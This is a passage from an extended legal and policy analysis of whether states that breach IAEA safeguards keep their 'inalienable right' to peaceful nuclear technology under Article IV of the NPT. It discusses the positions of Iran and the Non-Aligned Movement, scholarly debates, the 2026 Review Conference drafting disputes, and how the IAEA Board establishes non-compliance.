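They may still mean different things by "under safeguards". It can mean that a state has an agreement with the IAEA in force, or that inspectors can do what the agreement says. Iran asked in 2024 for an end to all restrictions on transfers to parties that "have an IAEA comprehensive safeguards agreement in force". The Non-Aligned states made a similar request in their 2010 paper. A government that had hidden a centrifuge plant for years would meet Iran's condition, because its agreement would have been in force the whole time, even though inspectors could not have checked the hidden plant.

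The difference has mattered in practice since June 2025. When the attacks began that month, the IAEA stopped verification and then withdrew its inspectors for safety. Iran's parliament passed a law the same month requiring the government to suspend all cooperation with the agency. According to Mehr News Agency, the law allows inspectors to enter only if the security of nuclear sites is guaranteed and the Supreme National Security Council approves. Darzi nonetheless told the General Assembly that Iran had neither abandoned nor formally suspended its safeguards obligations. In June 2026, Iran said that inspectors had returned to sites that had not been attacked, but that access to the bombed ones would require new procedures.

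Read literally, the mission's formula requires supervision, so it would not cover enrichment at a plant that inspectors cannot enter, whoever is to blame. If the attacks really made inspection impossible, Iran may not have violated its agreement by failing to admit inspectors, but any enrichment there would still be unsupervised and so fall outside the formula.

The remaining dispute is mostly about what a state may do after it has been caught breaking safeguards. Iran holds that the condition applies to the activity, so a government that hid an enrichment plant may keep enriching once inspectors have the access they need. The United States and the Europeans hold something closer to the view that the condition applies to the state's record, so other governments can ask it to stop permanently, or for some years while it earns back their trust. But in 2004 the Europeans asked for a suspension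 as a voluntary measure. The two sides also disagree about who judges whether supervision is adequate, and whether the plant should stay shut in the meantime.

"Unconditional" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the view. Its defenders, with the possible exception of Gharibabadi, accept conditions on how a state exercises the right. They deny that a state loses the right by breaking those conditions.

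### Joyner's bargain

Dan Joyner's 2011 book *Interpreting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* is the fullest scholarly defence of this position. The treaty's early drafts, which came from nuclear-weapon states, dealt only with non-proliferation. The articles on peaceful use and disarmament were added once other states joined the negotiation, and Joyner argues that there would have been no treaty without these articles. He concludes that the treaty rests on three "inherently linked, presumptively equal" pillars: peaceful use, non-proliferation and disarmament.

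The equality matters because lawyers interpret an unclear phrase in light of the treaty's object and purpose. If the purpose is to stop the spread of weapons, they tend to resolve doubts about Article IV against the state that wants sensitive technology. That tendency disappears if peaceful use is an equal purpose.

In a 2011 debate with Ford at the think tank Carnegie, Joyner relied on the Lotus principle that a state may do whatever international law does not forbid. The principle comes from a 1927 judgment in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. Joyner argued that, applied to Article IV, the principle leaves every state free to develop peaceful nuclear technology, limited only by the clear obligations in Articles I and II.

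Ford answered that the principle did not apply, because the non-nuclear-weapon states had agreed to a restriction. He argued that by accepting the words "in conformity with Articles I and II", they had waived any claim to the right while violating those articles. In Carnegie's summary, this argument sounds closer to forfeiture than most of Ford's 2005 speech. It is also narrower, because it does not mention Article III.

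Joyner and Ford both accept that Articles I and II limit the right. Joyner thinks they limit only what a state may do, while Ford thinks that breaking them also affects a state's standing. The Lotus principle, under which lawyers presume freedom where the parties agreed to nothing, cannot settle this because the two men disagree about what the parties agreed to. It does help Joyner a little with Article III, because the court was reluctant to presume a restriction that has to be inferred from another article.

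Joyner's idea of a bargain is a bigger problem for the unconditional reading than that reading's supporters tend to admit. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) also describes peaceful use as part of a "grand bargain". In most bargains, when one side fails to deliver, the other may withhold its part. If non-nuclear-weapon states received help with peaceful technology in exchange for renouncing weapons, a state that secretly pursues weapons has a poor claim to that help. Because this logic makes obligations conditional in both directions, it would also let non-nuclear-weapon states complain that the five nuclear-weapon states have not disarmed.

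The argument that states received the right in exchange for giving up nuclear weapons is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the right is older than the treaty, because a state cannot be given what it already has. A defender can avoid the contradiction by separating the two paragraphs of Article IV. The freedom to run a peaceful programme would be older than the treaty, and the bargain would have added the promise of cooperation. But then only the freedom is a good candidate for a right that survives violations. The claim to cooperation could fall under the ordinary rule that when one side breaks a bargain, the other may withhold what it promised.

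Norman Wulf, who led the American delegation to the 2000 Review Conference, criticised Joyner's book in *Misinterpreting the NPT*, published in Arms Control Today. He thought Joyner had disregarded the treaty's title, which mentions only non-proliferation. He also noted that Articles I and II contain flat prohibitions, whereas in Article IV the parties only undertake to "facilitate" the "fullest possible" exchange. He disagreed that non-nuclear-weapon states had renounced weapons as a favour and deserved something in return, since they gained security from their neighbours' promises to do the same. Before the 1995 decision to make the treaty permanent, an official in West Africa told the Americans that he did not fear his neighbours' nuclear ambitions then, but could not be sure he would feel the same in 25 years.

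Wulf is persuasive on supply. The United States attached conditions to nuclear exports before the treaty existed and continued to do so afterwards. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries set common rules for the trade, began to require importers to put all their nuclear activities under safeguards. Parties knew this when they extended the treaty indefinitely three years later. Most members of the group were non-nuclear-weapon states, so the practice was not just a policy of the five nuclear-weapon states. Treaty lawyers give weight to such practice when it shows how the parties understand a text. But Non-Aligned states have objected to export controls for decades, which makes it harder to claim that all parties share that understanding. Export conditions are also little help in judging a state's rights over a plant it built itself.

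Joyner also holds that a state can violate its safeguards agreement without violating the NPT. The remedies for the two would then be wholly separate, and the IAEA would handle a safeguards violation without affecting the state's rights under the treaty. Wulf replied that Article III requires safeguards to "be applied" to nuclear material, so a party that hides material from inspectors also violates the treaty. This seems right, at least for serious concealment. But it does not refute the unconditional reading, because the conformity clause does not mention Article III.

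Joyner thinks the agreed documents of Review Conferences can help to establish the treaty's legal meaning, while Wulf regards them only as political commitments. When the parties restated the Article IV right in their 2000 document, they added Article III, which covers safeguards, to the list of articles it must be exercised in conformity with. This addition counts against Joyner's own reading of Article IV if he is right about such documents, whereas Wulf's view would deprive the conditional reading of one of its better arguments.

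### How far Iran's supporters go

Iran presents its view as that of the Non-Aligned Movement, and the two share much of their language. Both insist that each state may develop a full national fuel cycle. But where their wording differs, Iran's is always less conditional. When the Non-Aligned states described the right in 2026, they quoted Article IV with its phrase "in conformity with Articles I and II", as they had in the Non-Aligned Movement's *The inalienable right to develop research, production and uses of nuclear energy* (2019). Iran left the phrase out of its 2024 paper. In a March 2026 paper that Pandey quotes, Iran called for parties to uphold the right "without any condition or discrimination".

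In 2010 the Non-Aligned group asked that no party be limited in exercising its rights "in conformity with the Treaty". Iran's request about "allegations of non-compliance" begins similarly but ends differently. In 2019 the group wrote that each state sets its fuel-cycle policy in accordance with "its rights and obligations under the Treaty". When Iran cited the group's position in 2024, it mentioned the right but not the obligations.

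Iran and the Non-Aligned states differ most sharply over the IAEA. In May 2026 the Non-Aligned states called it the "sole competent authority" for verifying safeguards obligations and expressed "full confidence" in its impartiality, but warned against attempts to politicise it. A month later Iran complained that the draft before the Board made the agency a tool in the "foreign policy toolbox of certain powers". A government that trusts the IAEA as the sole authority cannot easily dismiss its conclusions as allegations, but it can distinguish the inspectors, who report what they find, from the Board, where governments vote.

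The movement's members were far from united in Board votes on Iran. When the Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, only Venezuela voted against. Ghana, Peru and Singapore, all Non-Aligned, voted in favour, and Algeria, South Africa and Vietnam were among those that abstained. In February 2006, Cuba and Syria joined Venezuela in opposing the decision to report Iran to the Security Council. Egypt, Sri Lanka and Yemen supported it, and Indonesia abstained. These votes were about Iran's conduct, not Article IV, so a government could consistently vote against Iran and still believe that Iran kept its right. But they do suggest that many members did not see reporting Iran to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions, as an affront to that right.

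Some Non-Aligned states have also chosen to forgo enrichment and reprocessing. The United Arab Emirates promised to do neither in a 2009 agreement with the United States, and it bought power reactors from South Korea. It did not say that it had lost a right, and other members of the movement would have resisted any suggestion that they should make the same promise. Still, its decision shows that a Non-Aligned state can treat enrichment as something to give up in return for other benefits.

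The right to peaceful technology may not be the movement's main concern either. Wulf recalled that, while preparing for the 2000 conference, he had to insist on equal time for peaceful uses over the objections of the movement, whose members cared more about disarmament. Ford (2015), in *The 2015 NPT Review Conference and the Nonproliferation Regime*, reported that Iran, speaking for the movement that year, called disarmament the "highest priority" of the treaty's three pillars. Both men criticized the movement's positions, but their accounts agree and fit poorly with Joyner's claim that the pillars are equal.

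Russia supports Iran in similar terms. The American ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, said that Iran had "broken the rules" and was enriching to 60 per cent without a credible civilian purpose. Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy in Vienna, answered on X that Iran "is not obliged to abandon its nuclear program", which he called its inalienable right. As a claim about the whole programme, this is less controversial than it looks, because the Europeans never asked Iran to abandon nuclear power. Ulyanov did not say in the post whether another authority can order a state to stop part of its programme. Russia has acted as if one can, voting between 2006 and 2010 for several Security Council resolutions that required Iran to suspend enrichment.

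Ford's account of the 2015 conference suggests one reason the Iranian view can look more widely accepted than it is. Iran and Russia both claimed a right to enrich, and no delegation challenged them. The Americans were then close to an agreement that would let Iran keep enriching, although in January of that year a senior official had told a senator that Iran had no right to do so. Ford admitted that no delegation had ever set out or defended his own alternative in detail, and that the State Department's lawyers had refused to clear it. The delegations' silence may be ordinary diplomatic caution, so it is weak evidence of agreement. But it is a real weakness of the strictest reading that no government has been willing to defend it.

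### India, Israel and double standards

The most frequent complaint from Iran and the Non-Aligned states is that countries outside the treaty fare better than countries inside it. India never joined, and it tested nuclear explosives in 1974 and 1998. Yet in 2008, at American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from the rule that importers must have safeguards on all their nuclear activities. Even Wulf, who defends conditions on supply, calls the American decision "ill-advised". Israel has also stayed outside the treaty, and Karimi says it has at least 90 warheads. Israel joined the United States in attacking Iranian plants that had been under IAEA inspection. Najafi described this to the treaty's parties as an attack by a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty on a member's safeguarded facilities.

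The complaint about India is partly a complaint about the movement's own members. India helped to found the Non-Aligned Movement, and the suppliers decide by consensus, so South Africa and Belarus, which belong to both groups, could have blocked India's exemption but did not. In their 2026 statement the Non-Aligned states objected to supplies for "certain States that are not parties to the Treaty" without naming any. They have been more direct about Israel, proposing in 2010 that every party prohibit all nuclear transfers and assistance to it as long as it remained outside the treaty without safeguards on all its facilities.

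The movement speaks of the inalienable right of "each State", which on its face includes India and Israel, yet that proposal would deny them any foreign help. The two positions are consistent if a state's freedom to develop nuclear technology is separate from its claim to cooperation. But the proposal makes cooperation depend on accepting the treaty's obligations, and that condition could easily be extended to keeping them. A state that joins and then deceives the inspectors seems to have no better claim on suppliers than one that never joined. The movement could answer that a member under inspection is still less dangerous than an outsider. That would be a reason to keep supplying the member under strict controls, but it would hardly oblige suppliers to do so.

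Some complaints also concern unequal treatment among parties to the treaty. Xinjun Zhang, in a 2024 book chapter that Pandey quotes, writes that advanced industrial countries that can do sensitive nuclear work may enjoy a broader "inalienable right" than others. Legally, this comparison is more relevant than one with India or Israel, because the words "without discrimination" in Article IV protect parties to the treaty, and those two states are not parties. The IAEA Board has also reacted differently to safeguards failures in different countries.

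The usual reply is that unequal enforcement does not excuse a breach. Israel never signed the treaty and so cannot violate it, whereas Iran chose to be bound. Iran owes its duty to declare its nuclear material to all the other parties, including many that had no say in India's exemption and have no nuclear weapons on their soil. Ford levelled the same charge at the critics in 2015, observing that some of the governments most offended by Israel's presumed arsenal were helping Iran towards the means to build one. This may show that those governments are inconsistent, but it does not answer their complaint, since the suppliers can be inconsistent as well.

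The reply is sound but incomplete. If two states commit the same violation and only one is penalized, penalizing both would also end the unfairness, so equal treatment is compatible with a rule under which every violator loses something. The complaint is stronger against letting individual governments decide who has broken the rules, because their record with India and Israel suggests that friendship will affect their decisions. The complaint is also relevant to whether states will stay in the treaty. Karimi warns that if a state outside the treaty can bomb a member's inspected plants, other governments may reconsider membership or keep the means to build a weapon in reserve.

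## What the treaty's parties have agreed together

Joyner and Wulf disagree about whether the documents that Review Conferences adopt help settle the treaty's legal meaning. Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) requires an interpreter to take into account "any subsequent agreement between the parties" about the interpretation or application of a treaty, as well as later practice that shows such an agreement. International courts treat this rule as customary law, so it applies to the NPT even though the treaty is a year older than the convention, and it binds the United States and Iran even though neither has ratified the convention.

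The rule makes sense because the parties to a treaty are entitled to decide together what it means. If they had all agreed that a state has the Article IV right only while it complies with its safeguards agreement, Iran would gain little from pointing out that the drafters left Article III out of Article IV.

### What a conference document can do

An interpreter considers a later agreement between the parties alongside the treaty's text, but the agreement doesn't change that text. Changing it requires an amendment under Article VIII, which needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA Board. An amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

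Delegates at a Review Conference mostly record concerns and ask one another to do things, rather than interpret the treaty. In 2018 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded that a decision by such a conference can count as a later agreement on what the treaty means if it expresses agreement in substance. Adoption by consensus can be enough, but consensus only requires that nobody objects, and a government may let a sentence pass because it reads it differently from other governments. MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from an Indian defence institute, partly credits the success of the third conference to "agreeing to disagree", a device of that conference's president, Mohamed Shaker. Governments may therefore adopt a document by consensus while still disagreeing about some of its contents.

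Other conference papers have even less standing. In 2024 the chair of a preparatory meeting warned in a United Nations document that his summary was "not agreed language" and did not reflect consensus.

### The wording in 1995, 2000 and 2010

The 1995 conference made the treaty permanent. The parties adopted "simply three decisions and a resolution" there without a vote (Elbahtimy 2026, *The Clock Ticks Down*). In the decision on principles for non-proliferation and disarmament, they attached particular importance to the exercise of the inalienable right to peaceful nuclear technology "in conformity with articles I, II as well as III".

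In 2000 the parties restated Article IV, reaffirming that nothing in the treaty affects the inalienable right to peaceful nuclear energy "in conformity with articles I, II and III". In the same paragraph they confirmed that others should respect "each country's choices and decisions" in this field and not jeopardise its fuel-cycle policies.

The 2010 document contains a plan of 64 actions, which the parties agreed on, and a review of the treaty's record, which the conference president issued on his own responsibility. Action 47 of the plan repeats the promise to respect each country's choices, under a general call to act in line with all the treaty's provisions. Japan's delegate recalled in 2026 that the 2010 text also added Article IV to the list of articles that states must comply with when they exercise their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

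The addition of Article III supports the conditional reading. Zarate had to infer that the right depends on safeguards, whereas here the parties wrote it down twice. The addition makes more violations relevant, but the parties kept the phrase before the list, "in conformity with", which could still describe either the activities that the right covers or the state that holds it. The addition also weakens Iran's position less than one might expect, because Iran itself defends enrichment on the assumption that the IAEA will supervise it.

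The promise to respect national choices supports the case made by Iran and the Non-Aligned states, particularly against the view that the right excludes enrichment altogether. It is a weaker defence for violators, because in 2000 the parties made the promise directly after the conformity clause and so presumably meant lawful choices. States can also respect a choice without selling the technology to carry it out.

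The parties did not write in any of these three documents that a violator loses the right. In 2000, they took up safeguards problems in both North Korea and Iraq but did not declare that either country's right had lapsed.

### Resolution 1887

The Security Council came somewhat closer in September 2009, at a meeting that President Obama chaired. In resolution 1887 it observed that a party's enjoyment of the treaty's benefits "can be assured only by its compliance" with its obligations. All fifteen members voted in favour, including Libya, which had given up a secret nuclear weapons programme six years earlier.

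This supports Ford's advice that states out of compliance should not receive Article IV benefits, but it fits less well with the claim that they forfeit the right itself. "Benefits" most naturally means help from other states, and if only compliance can assure that help, a violator cannot count on it. A government could accept this and still believe that the violator keeps its right to run its own reactors.

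The observation also creates no obligation. UN members promise in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. The observation is in the operative part of the resolution, where decisions normally appear, but the Council only "notes" it and orders nothing. It is not a later agreement under the Vienna Convention either, because the Council's fifteen members cannot agree on behalf of the treaty's 191 parties.

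Elsewhere in the resolution, the Council encouraged suppliers to write into their contracts that they may demand their material and equipment back if the IAEA Board later finds the buyer in non-compliance. Twelve countries repeated this advice almost word for word in the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference of the Parties* (2026). The advice suggests that these governments did not think a non-compliance finding gives suppliers this right by itself, because if it did, suppliers would hardly need the buyer's consent.

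### The argument over Article III in May 2026

The same twelve countries, which include Australia, Germany, Japan, Nigeria and the Philippines, asked the 2026 Review Conference to reaffirm Article IV, which they described as stipulating a right "in conformity with Articles I, II and III of the Treaty". Article IV does not mention Article III. The twelve had attributed the formula of 2000 to the treaty itself, which shows how familiar that formula has become to some governments. The conference's draft agenda, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials related to the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), referred only to "articles I and II".

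Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese ambassador who presided, included references to Articles III and IV in an early draft but removed them in his second revision, leaving the treaty's own wording. Delegates argued about the deletion on the afternoon of 18 May, according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026). Japan's delegate wanted both references restored, calling the inclusion of Article III in 1995 and the later addition of Article IV a "conscious political choice" that the parties should preserve. Egypt's delegate, speaking for the Arab Group, replied that Viet's paragraph was "the exact text" of Article IV and could not accept edits that gave "an impression of conditionality".

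The division cut across the usual blocs. Cuba, South Africa and Cameroon, all members of the Non-Aligned Movement, sided with Japan on restoring Articles III and IV. South Africa's delegate wanted to link peaceful uses to disarmament as well as safeguards, to prevent a "selective or partial interpretation" of the treaty. Two of the twelve countries behind the March paper argued the other way. The Philippines warned against "reinterpreting the actual treaty text", and Germany agreed with Egypt that a paragraph about Article IV should mention only Articles I and II.

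Australia suggested writing "in conformity with all the provisions of the treaty" to avoid choosing which articles to name. Britain and Spain agreed, and the United States, France and the Netherlands wanted the phrase in the next paragraph, which was also about peaceful uses. Iran's delegate objected that peaceful nuclear energy has no connection with disarmament obligations. The objection has merit because "all the provisions" includes Article VI, under which the parties must pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith. If the right depended on conformity with every article, a nuclear-weapon state that neglected disarmament would have no right to its own nuclear power stations. Britain and the United States more plausibly meant only that states should obey the whole treaty while using nuclear energy, and the parties may have meant no more than that when they added the reference to Article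 III in 1995 and 2000.

Iran was not entirely consistent either. Its delegate refused any change to the treaty's wording on the right, but later that afternoon proposed a new paragraph reaffirming the 1995 decisions and the 2000 final document, both of which contain the reference to Article III. Iran probably wanted them for their promises on disarmament, but proposing to reaffirm them without reservation makes it somewhat harder for Iran to reject that reference.

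The delegates came closest to discussing forfeiture when they reached a paragraph on how breaches undermine the treaty. Russia's delegate wanted to delete it. He said that if the paragraph was meant to declare that states "accused of violating the treaty would be losing their rights", that was "not correct at all", and that deciding what measures to take was up to the UN. The United States, Japan, Germany and the Arab Group wanted to keep the paragraph, but none of them argued that such states lose their rights. The American delegate said only that compliance had dominated the conference. In a separate exchange, Britain's delegate remarked that "there are no compliance provisions within the Treaty itself", which is one of the better arguments for reading the right as unconditional.

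The texts that the parties adopted in 1995 and 2000 remain valid despite the disagreement in 2026, but they are less convincing as a settled interpretation because several governments now regard the mention of Article III as an attempt to rewrite the treaty. The texts are good evidence that the parties expect peaceful nuclear work to take place under safeguards, but poor evidence that they expect a state that breaks safeguards to lose its right to peaceful nuclear technology.

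Goodman, who took part in every review cycle from 1995 until he retired in 2025, had predicted this kind of trouble. He wrote in March 2026 that debates over these rights tend to be "both bitter and pointless", and that negotiators could reach consensus only on text that quotes or refers to the treaty "without elaboration". However, the parties did elaborate in the documents of 1995 and 2000, and nobody blocked them. His claim was more accurate as a forecast for 2026, though even quoting Article IV correctly caused an argument that year.

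Viet drastically shortened the text on 21 May. Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026) reports that the third revision had seven preambular paragraphs, down from nineteen in the second. The fourth and last revision kept a section on peaceful uses, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The UN report's detailed list of changes covers disarmament, Iran, Ukraine and North Korea, and includes no clause under which a violator would lose the Article IV right.

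Governments also disagreed over how firmly to endorse the earlier documents. The Arms Control Association's press release, *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty* (2026), described the final draft as reaffirming the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010. Rauf's *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026) compared the last two versions paragraph by paragraph and found that the parties would only have "recalled" those commitments. Rauf is sharply critical of nearly everyone involved, but his close comparison is more reliable on wording than a press release.

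### Iran and the failure of the conference

Iran's record caused a dispute on the first day. The Non-Aligned Movement had nominated Iran as one of about 35 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post. The United States led a long objection, but Iran took the post. Three states formally dissociated themselves from its election, and the United Arab Emirates later became the fourth, according to the United Nations' *(16th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026). The Emirates belongs to the movement that had nominated Iran. The episode shows that a non-compliance finding has little effect on a state's formal standing among the parties, since Iran could still hold office at a conference on the treaty it was accused of breaking.

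The United States then wanted the final document to refer to Iran's non-compliance. On 18 May its delegate asked that a paragraph on compliance cite the IAEA Board's resolution 2025/38 and five Security Council resolutions. Flatoff and Kimball report that many other governments wanted the conference to express concern over the Board's finding. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* describes how Iran refused to let the parties name its programme at all.

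Viet's second revision had supported a diplomatic solution and called for cooperation over undeclared nuclear material. He replaced this with a tougher sentence, and in the last draft he bracketed the whole paragraph, now number 15, to show that the parties had not agreed on it. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, reproduces the paragraph in full. The parties would have expressed serious concern about unresolved non-compliance with safeguards agreements, without saying whose, and called for a prompt return to compliance. They would then have emphasised that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

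Iran had accepted very similar words in the preamble to the 2015 nuclear agreement, where it reaffirmed that under no circumstances would it ever seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. But in 2026 the other parties would have declared this about Iran, in a paragraph about violations. "Never" also goes further than Article II, which binds a state only while it remains a party. The paragraph concerns weapons and safeguards, however. It contains no claim that Iran had lost its right to peaceful nuclear energy, or even its right to enrich, and the American representative said on the last day that his delegation had been prepared to accept the draft.

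Flatoff and Kimball report that Iran also objected when Viet dropped language from an earlier draft condemning the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's safeguarded facilities. The last draft kept broader language about attacks or threats against peaceful nuclear facilities, but that language did not mention Iran. From Tehran's point of view, the conference was therefore preparing to name Iran but not the countries that had bombed its plants.

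Viet circulated the last draft around midnight before the final day, 22 May. That morning he told the delegates that it would not reach consensus and suspended the meeting for more consultations. When they returned at about 5 p.m., he announced that he would not put the document forward. He could have forced a decision, which would have made the objecting government block the text in public. He later told reporters that he had wanted to stay neutral, and that "no one [state] blocked consensus" because he had never asked for it. The American representative nonetheless accused Iran of "holding Treaty members hostage".

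Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) concludes that review conferences cannot be the main forum for judging active crises. Any party present can block a document, including the party it criticises, so the parties could declare at a Review Conference that a particular violator had lost its right only if that state let them. They could more easily agree on a general rule before any state was accused, but they did not do so in 1995, 2000 or 2010, and their next Review Conference is in 2031.

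## How a safeguards violation is established, and by whom

The IAEA Board can find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement even if that state objects, whereas a state can block a Review Conference document that criticises it. The Board's 35 governments usually look for consensus, but if they cannot reach it they vote, and a majority of those voting is enough. If a state does lose any rights under Article IV because of a violation, a Board finding is therefore the most likely trigger.

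The NPT does not say who decides whether a party has violated it. Squassoni (2006) noted in *NPT Compliance Issues*, a paper for the US Congress, that the treaty contains nothing on how to assess compliance, settle disputes about it or respond when a party fails to comply. Carlson, then head of Australia's safeguards office, wrote in *Defining Noncompliance* (2009) that the IAEA's process is nonetheless "the only established mechanism" for determining non-compliance with the treaty. But the IAEA's Board of Governors decides only whether a state has kept its own agreement with the IAEA, not whether it has kept the NPT as a whole.

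### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out the procedure. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the agency's staff and must pass the report to the Board. The Board, a body of governments, decides whether the allegation is true and serious enough for a finding of non-compliance. It "shall call upon" the state to remedy any non-compliance that it "finds to have occurred", and "shall report" the matter to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

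Each non-nuclear-weapon party also has a safeguards agreement that follows a 1972 model, INFCIRC/153, which appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Under paragraph 18 of the model, the Board can demand any action it considers "essential and urgent" for verifying that a state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons, even while the state disputes the matter. Under paragraph 19, if the Board finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion", the Board "may" make the reports described in the Statute. It must take account of how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board.

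The Statute's "shall" and the agreement's "may" have caused some argument. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations*, written after Iran admitted to an undeclared plant near Qom in 2009, called the Statute's phrasing "not permissive, but mandatory". If "may" gives the Board a choice, however, the Board could find a violation without reporting it. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, rejects that reading, relying on a once-classified American review of the negotiations. According to the review, paragraph 19 was meant to let the Board act "even when it cannot reach a definitive finding of non-compliance". On this account, "may" widens the Board's powers without releasing it from the duty to report. American participants in the negotiations wrote the review, though experts from other countries who had also taken part checked it.

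In practice the Board has been more relaxed than either text suggests. The Statute sets no deadline for reporting, and the Board waited more than four months to report Iran after its finding in 2005 and almost fifteen months after its finding in 2025. Findlay (2016) recounts in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* that the Board reported Romania and Libya to the Security Council "for information purposes only", and the Council accordingly took no action. Findlay adds that none of the cases up to then had followed the simple procedure in the Statute.

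A state that disagrees with a finding has few ways to challenge it. It can ask the Board to consider any question about its agreement and can take part in the discussion. Most disputes under the agreement can go to a panel of three arbitrators, but paragraph 22 of the model agreement excludes findings under paragraph 19 and any action the Board takes because of them. Under the Statute, disputes about its meaning go to the International Court of Justice. Only states can be parties there, so a government might sue another member over the Statute but could not sue the Board. Iran's complaint that an accusation alone should not cost a state its rights has some force because, although the Board hears the accused state, its members are governments with their own interests and nobody reviews their findings.

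### Four kinds of failure

A state can fail to meet its safeguards obligations in several ways, and different people judge them. Public debate tends to treat every safeguards problem as a violation of the NPT.

The mildest violations are reporting failures, such as when a government sends in an inventory late or a laboratory forgets to declare a small amount of material. Carlson lists misunderstanding, poor training and weak national regulators among the causes. The IAEA's staff have settled some cases of undeclared material directly with the state, without bringing them to the Board.

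Non-compliance with the safeguards agreement is more serious, and establishing it requires a decision by the Board. The Statute's wording could cover a breach of any condition in the agreement. Carlson infers a higher threshold from the duty to inform the Security Council, which is responsible for international peace and security. In his view, a breach amounts to non-compliance only if it has actual or potential significance for the spread of nuclear weapons, because otherwise the Council would have to be informed of many accounting errors.

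A state that breaches Article III breaches the NPT, and it owes its Article III obligations to the treaty's other parties as well as to the IAEA. Carlson thinks that non-compliance with an NPT safeguards agreement always violates Article III. Squassoni is more cautious and finds "no automatic translation" from safeguards violations into NPT violations. Arms Control Law's *Does Noncompliance with a CSA Per Se Constitute Breach of the NPT?* (2013) also distinguishes the treaty from the IAEA's agreements with individual states, and argues that the agency has authority only over the agreements. Carlson seems right about serious cases because, as Wulf argued against Joyner, a state that hides material has not let the IAEA apply safeguards to it. But lawyers and governments draw this conclusion afterwards, and the Board does not vote on it.

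A state breaches Article II by making or seeking a nuclear weapon. Inspectors do not check for this directly, because safeguards track nuclear material. After Libya gave up its weapons programme, its officials handed over documents proving that it had sought a bomb. In its resolution, the Board nonetheless stated only that Libya had not complied with its safeguards agreement, as Squassoni points out. The Board is therefore unlikely to find a breach of Article II in most other cases, where the evidence is more ambiguous.

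Individual governments can and do conclude for themselves that a state has committed a violation. In a report to Congress covering 2004, the US Secretary of State accused Iran of violating Articles II and III of the NPT. Squassoni observes that the accusation assumes there is a way to find a state in breach of Article II, but the treaty provides none. The only option left is to presume that a state has bad intentions if it leaves a safeguards violation uncorrected.

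A state can commit a more serious failure without committing a milder one. For example, engineers could design a bomb and machine its casing without handling any uranium. Under the purpose test that Foster gave the Senate in 1968, making parts that are useful only in a bomb would violate Article II. But the state might still be complying with its safeguards agreement, which covers nuclear material and the plants that handle it.

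### What "not able to verify" establishes

If the Board found that a state had diverted uranium to a nuclear weapon, it would come very close to finding a breach of Article II. Carlson defines diversion as using nuclear material for a prohibited purpose, which under the NPT means a weapon. He includes material that the state never declared, because paragraph 19 refers to material "required to be safeguarded", and a state must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. A 2001 IAEA glossary caused confusion by describing diversion more narrowly, as the undeclared removal of declared material from an inspected plant. Iran's claim that the agency has never reported the diversion of a single gram is stronger under the glossary's definition than under Carlson's.

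But the Board rarely has that sort of proof, and the drafters of the model agreement did not expect it to. Inspectors are unlikely to find a finished bomb, because a government about to be caught would keep them out and dispute whether refusing entry is a violation. The drafters therefore let the Board act when the IAEA cannot verify that there has been no diversion, and they set inspectors the goal of detecting diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown".

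The IAEA's Board can find a state in non-compliance without establishing that it has a weapons programme. A finding that the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" is compatible with a secret weapon, but also with a disorganised storeroom, a frightened government or a bombed building. In February 1993 the IAEA asked North Korea for a special inspection, and North Korea refused. The Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April without establishing that a weapons programme existed. North Korea exploded a nuclear device in 2006, so the suspicion was well founded.

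In some cases, Carlson writes, the Board cannot conclude that there was diversion simply because it does not know the purpose. It needs enough evidence to make diversion more likely than not, which he calls the usual standard in international fact-finding. If a state has failed to declare material, the Board may start by presuming that this was part of a plan to divert it, and the state has to show otherwise. But if a state refuses to cooperate at all, Carlson considers frustrating the agreement sufficient grounds for a finding, and the Board does not need to reach a view on diversion. Other governments cannot tell for certain from such a finding whether the state wants a bomb.

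These rules are sensible for deciding when to raise an alarm, because an inspectorate that waited for certainty would give its warning after the state had the weapon. They are less suitable for deciding when to take away a right, because the state would be punished for something nobody has shown it did. A finding under paragraph 19 is enough for the conditional reading only if Zarate is right to read Article III into Article IV's conformity clause, which omits it. Otherwise, somebody has to judge separately what the state's nuclear work was for.

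### Romania, South Korea and Egypt

By 2022 the Board had reported six states to the Security Council: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. South Korea and Egypt had also carried out undeclared nuclear work, which came before the Board in 2004 and 2005. The Board considered their breaches serious but did not find either country in non-compliance. The table below shows four of the factors that Carlson compared in 2009, when the Syrian case was still open.

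| State | Evidence of a weapons purpose | Undeclared production of fissile material | Intention to scale up | Obstruction of inspectors | Non-compliance finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1991 |
| Romania | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 1992 |
| North Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1993 |
| Libya | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 2004 |
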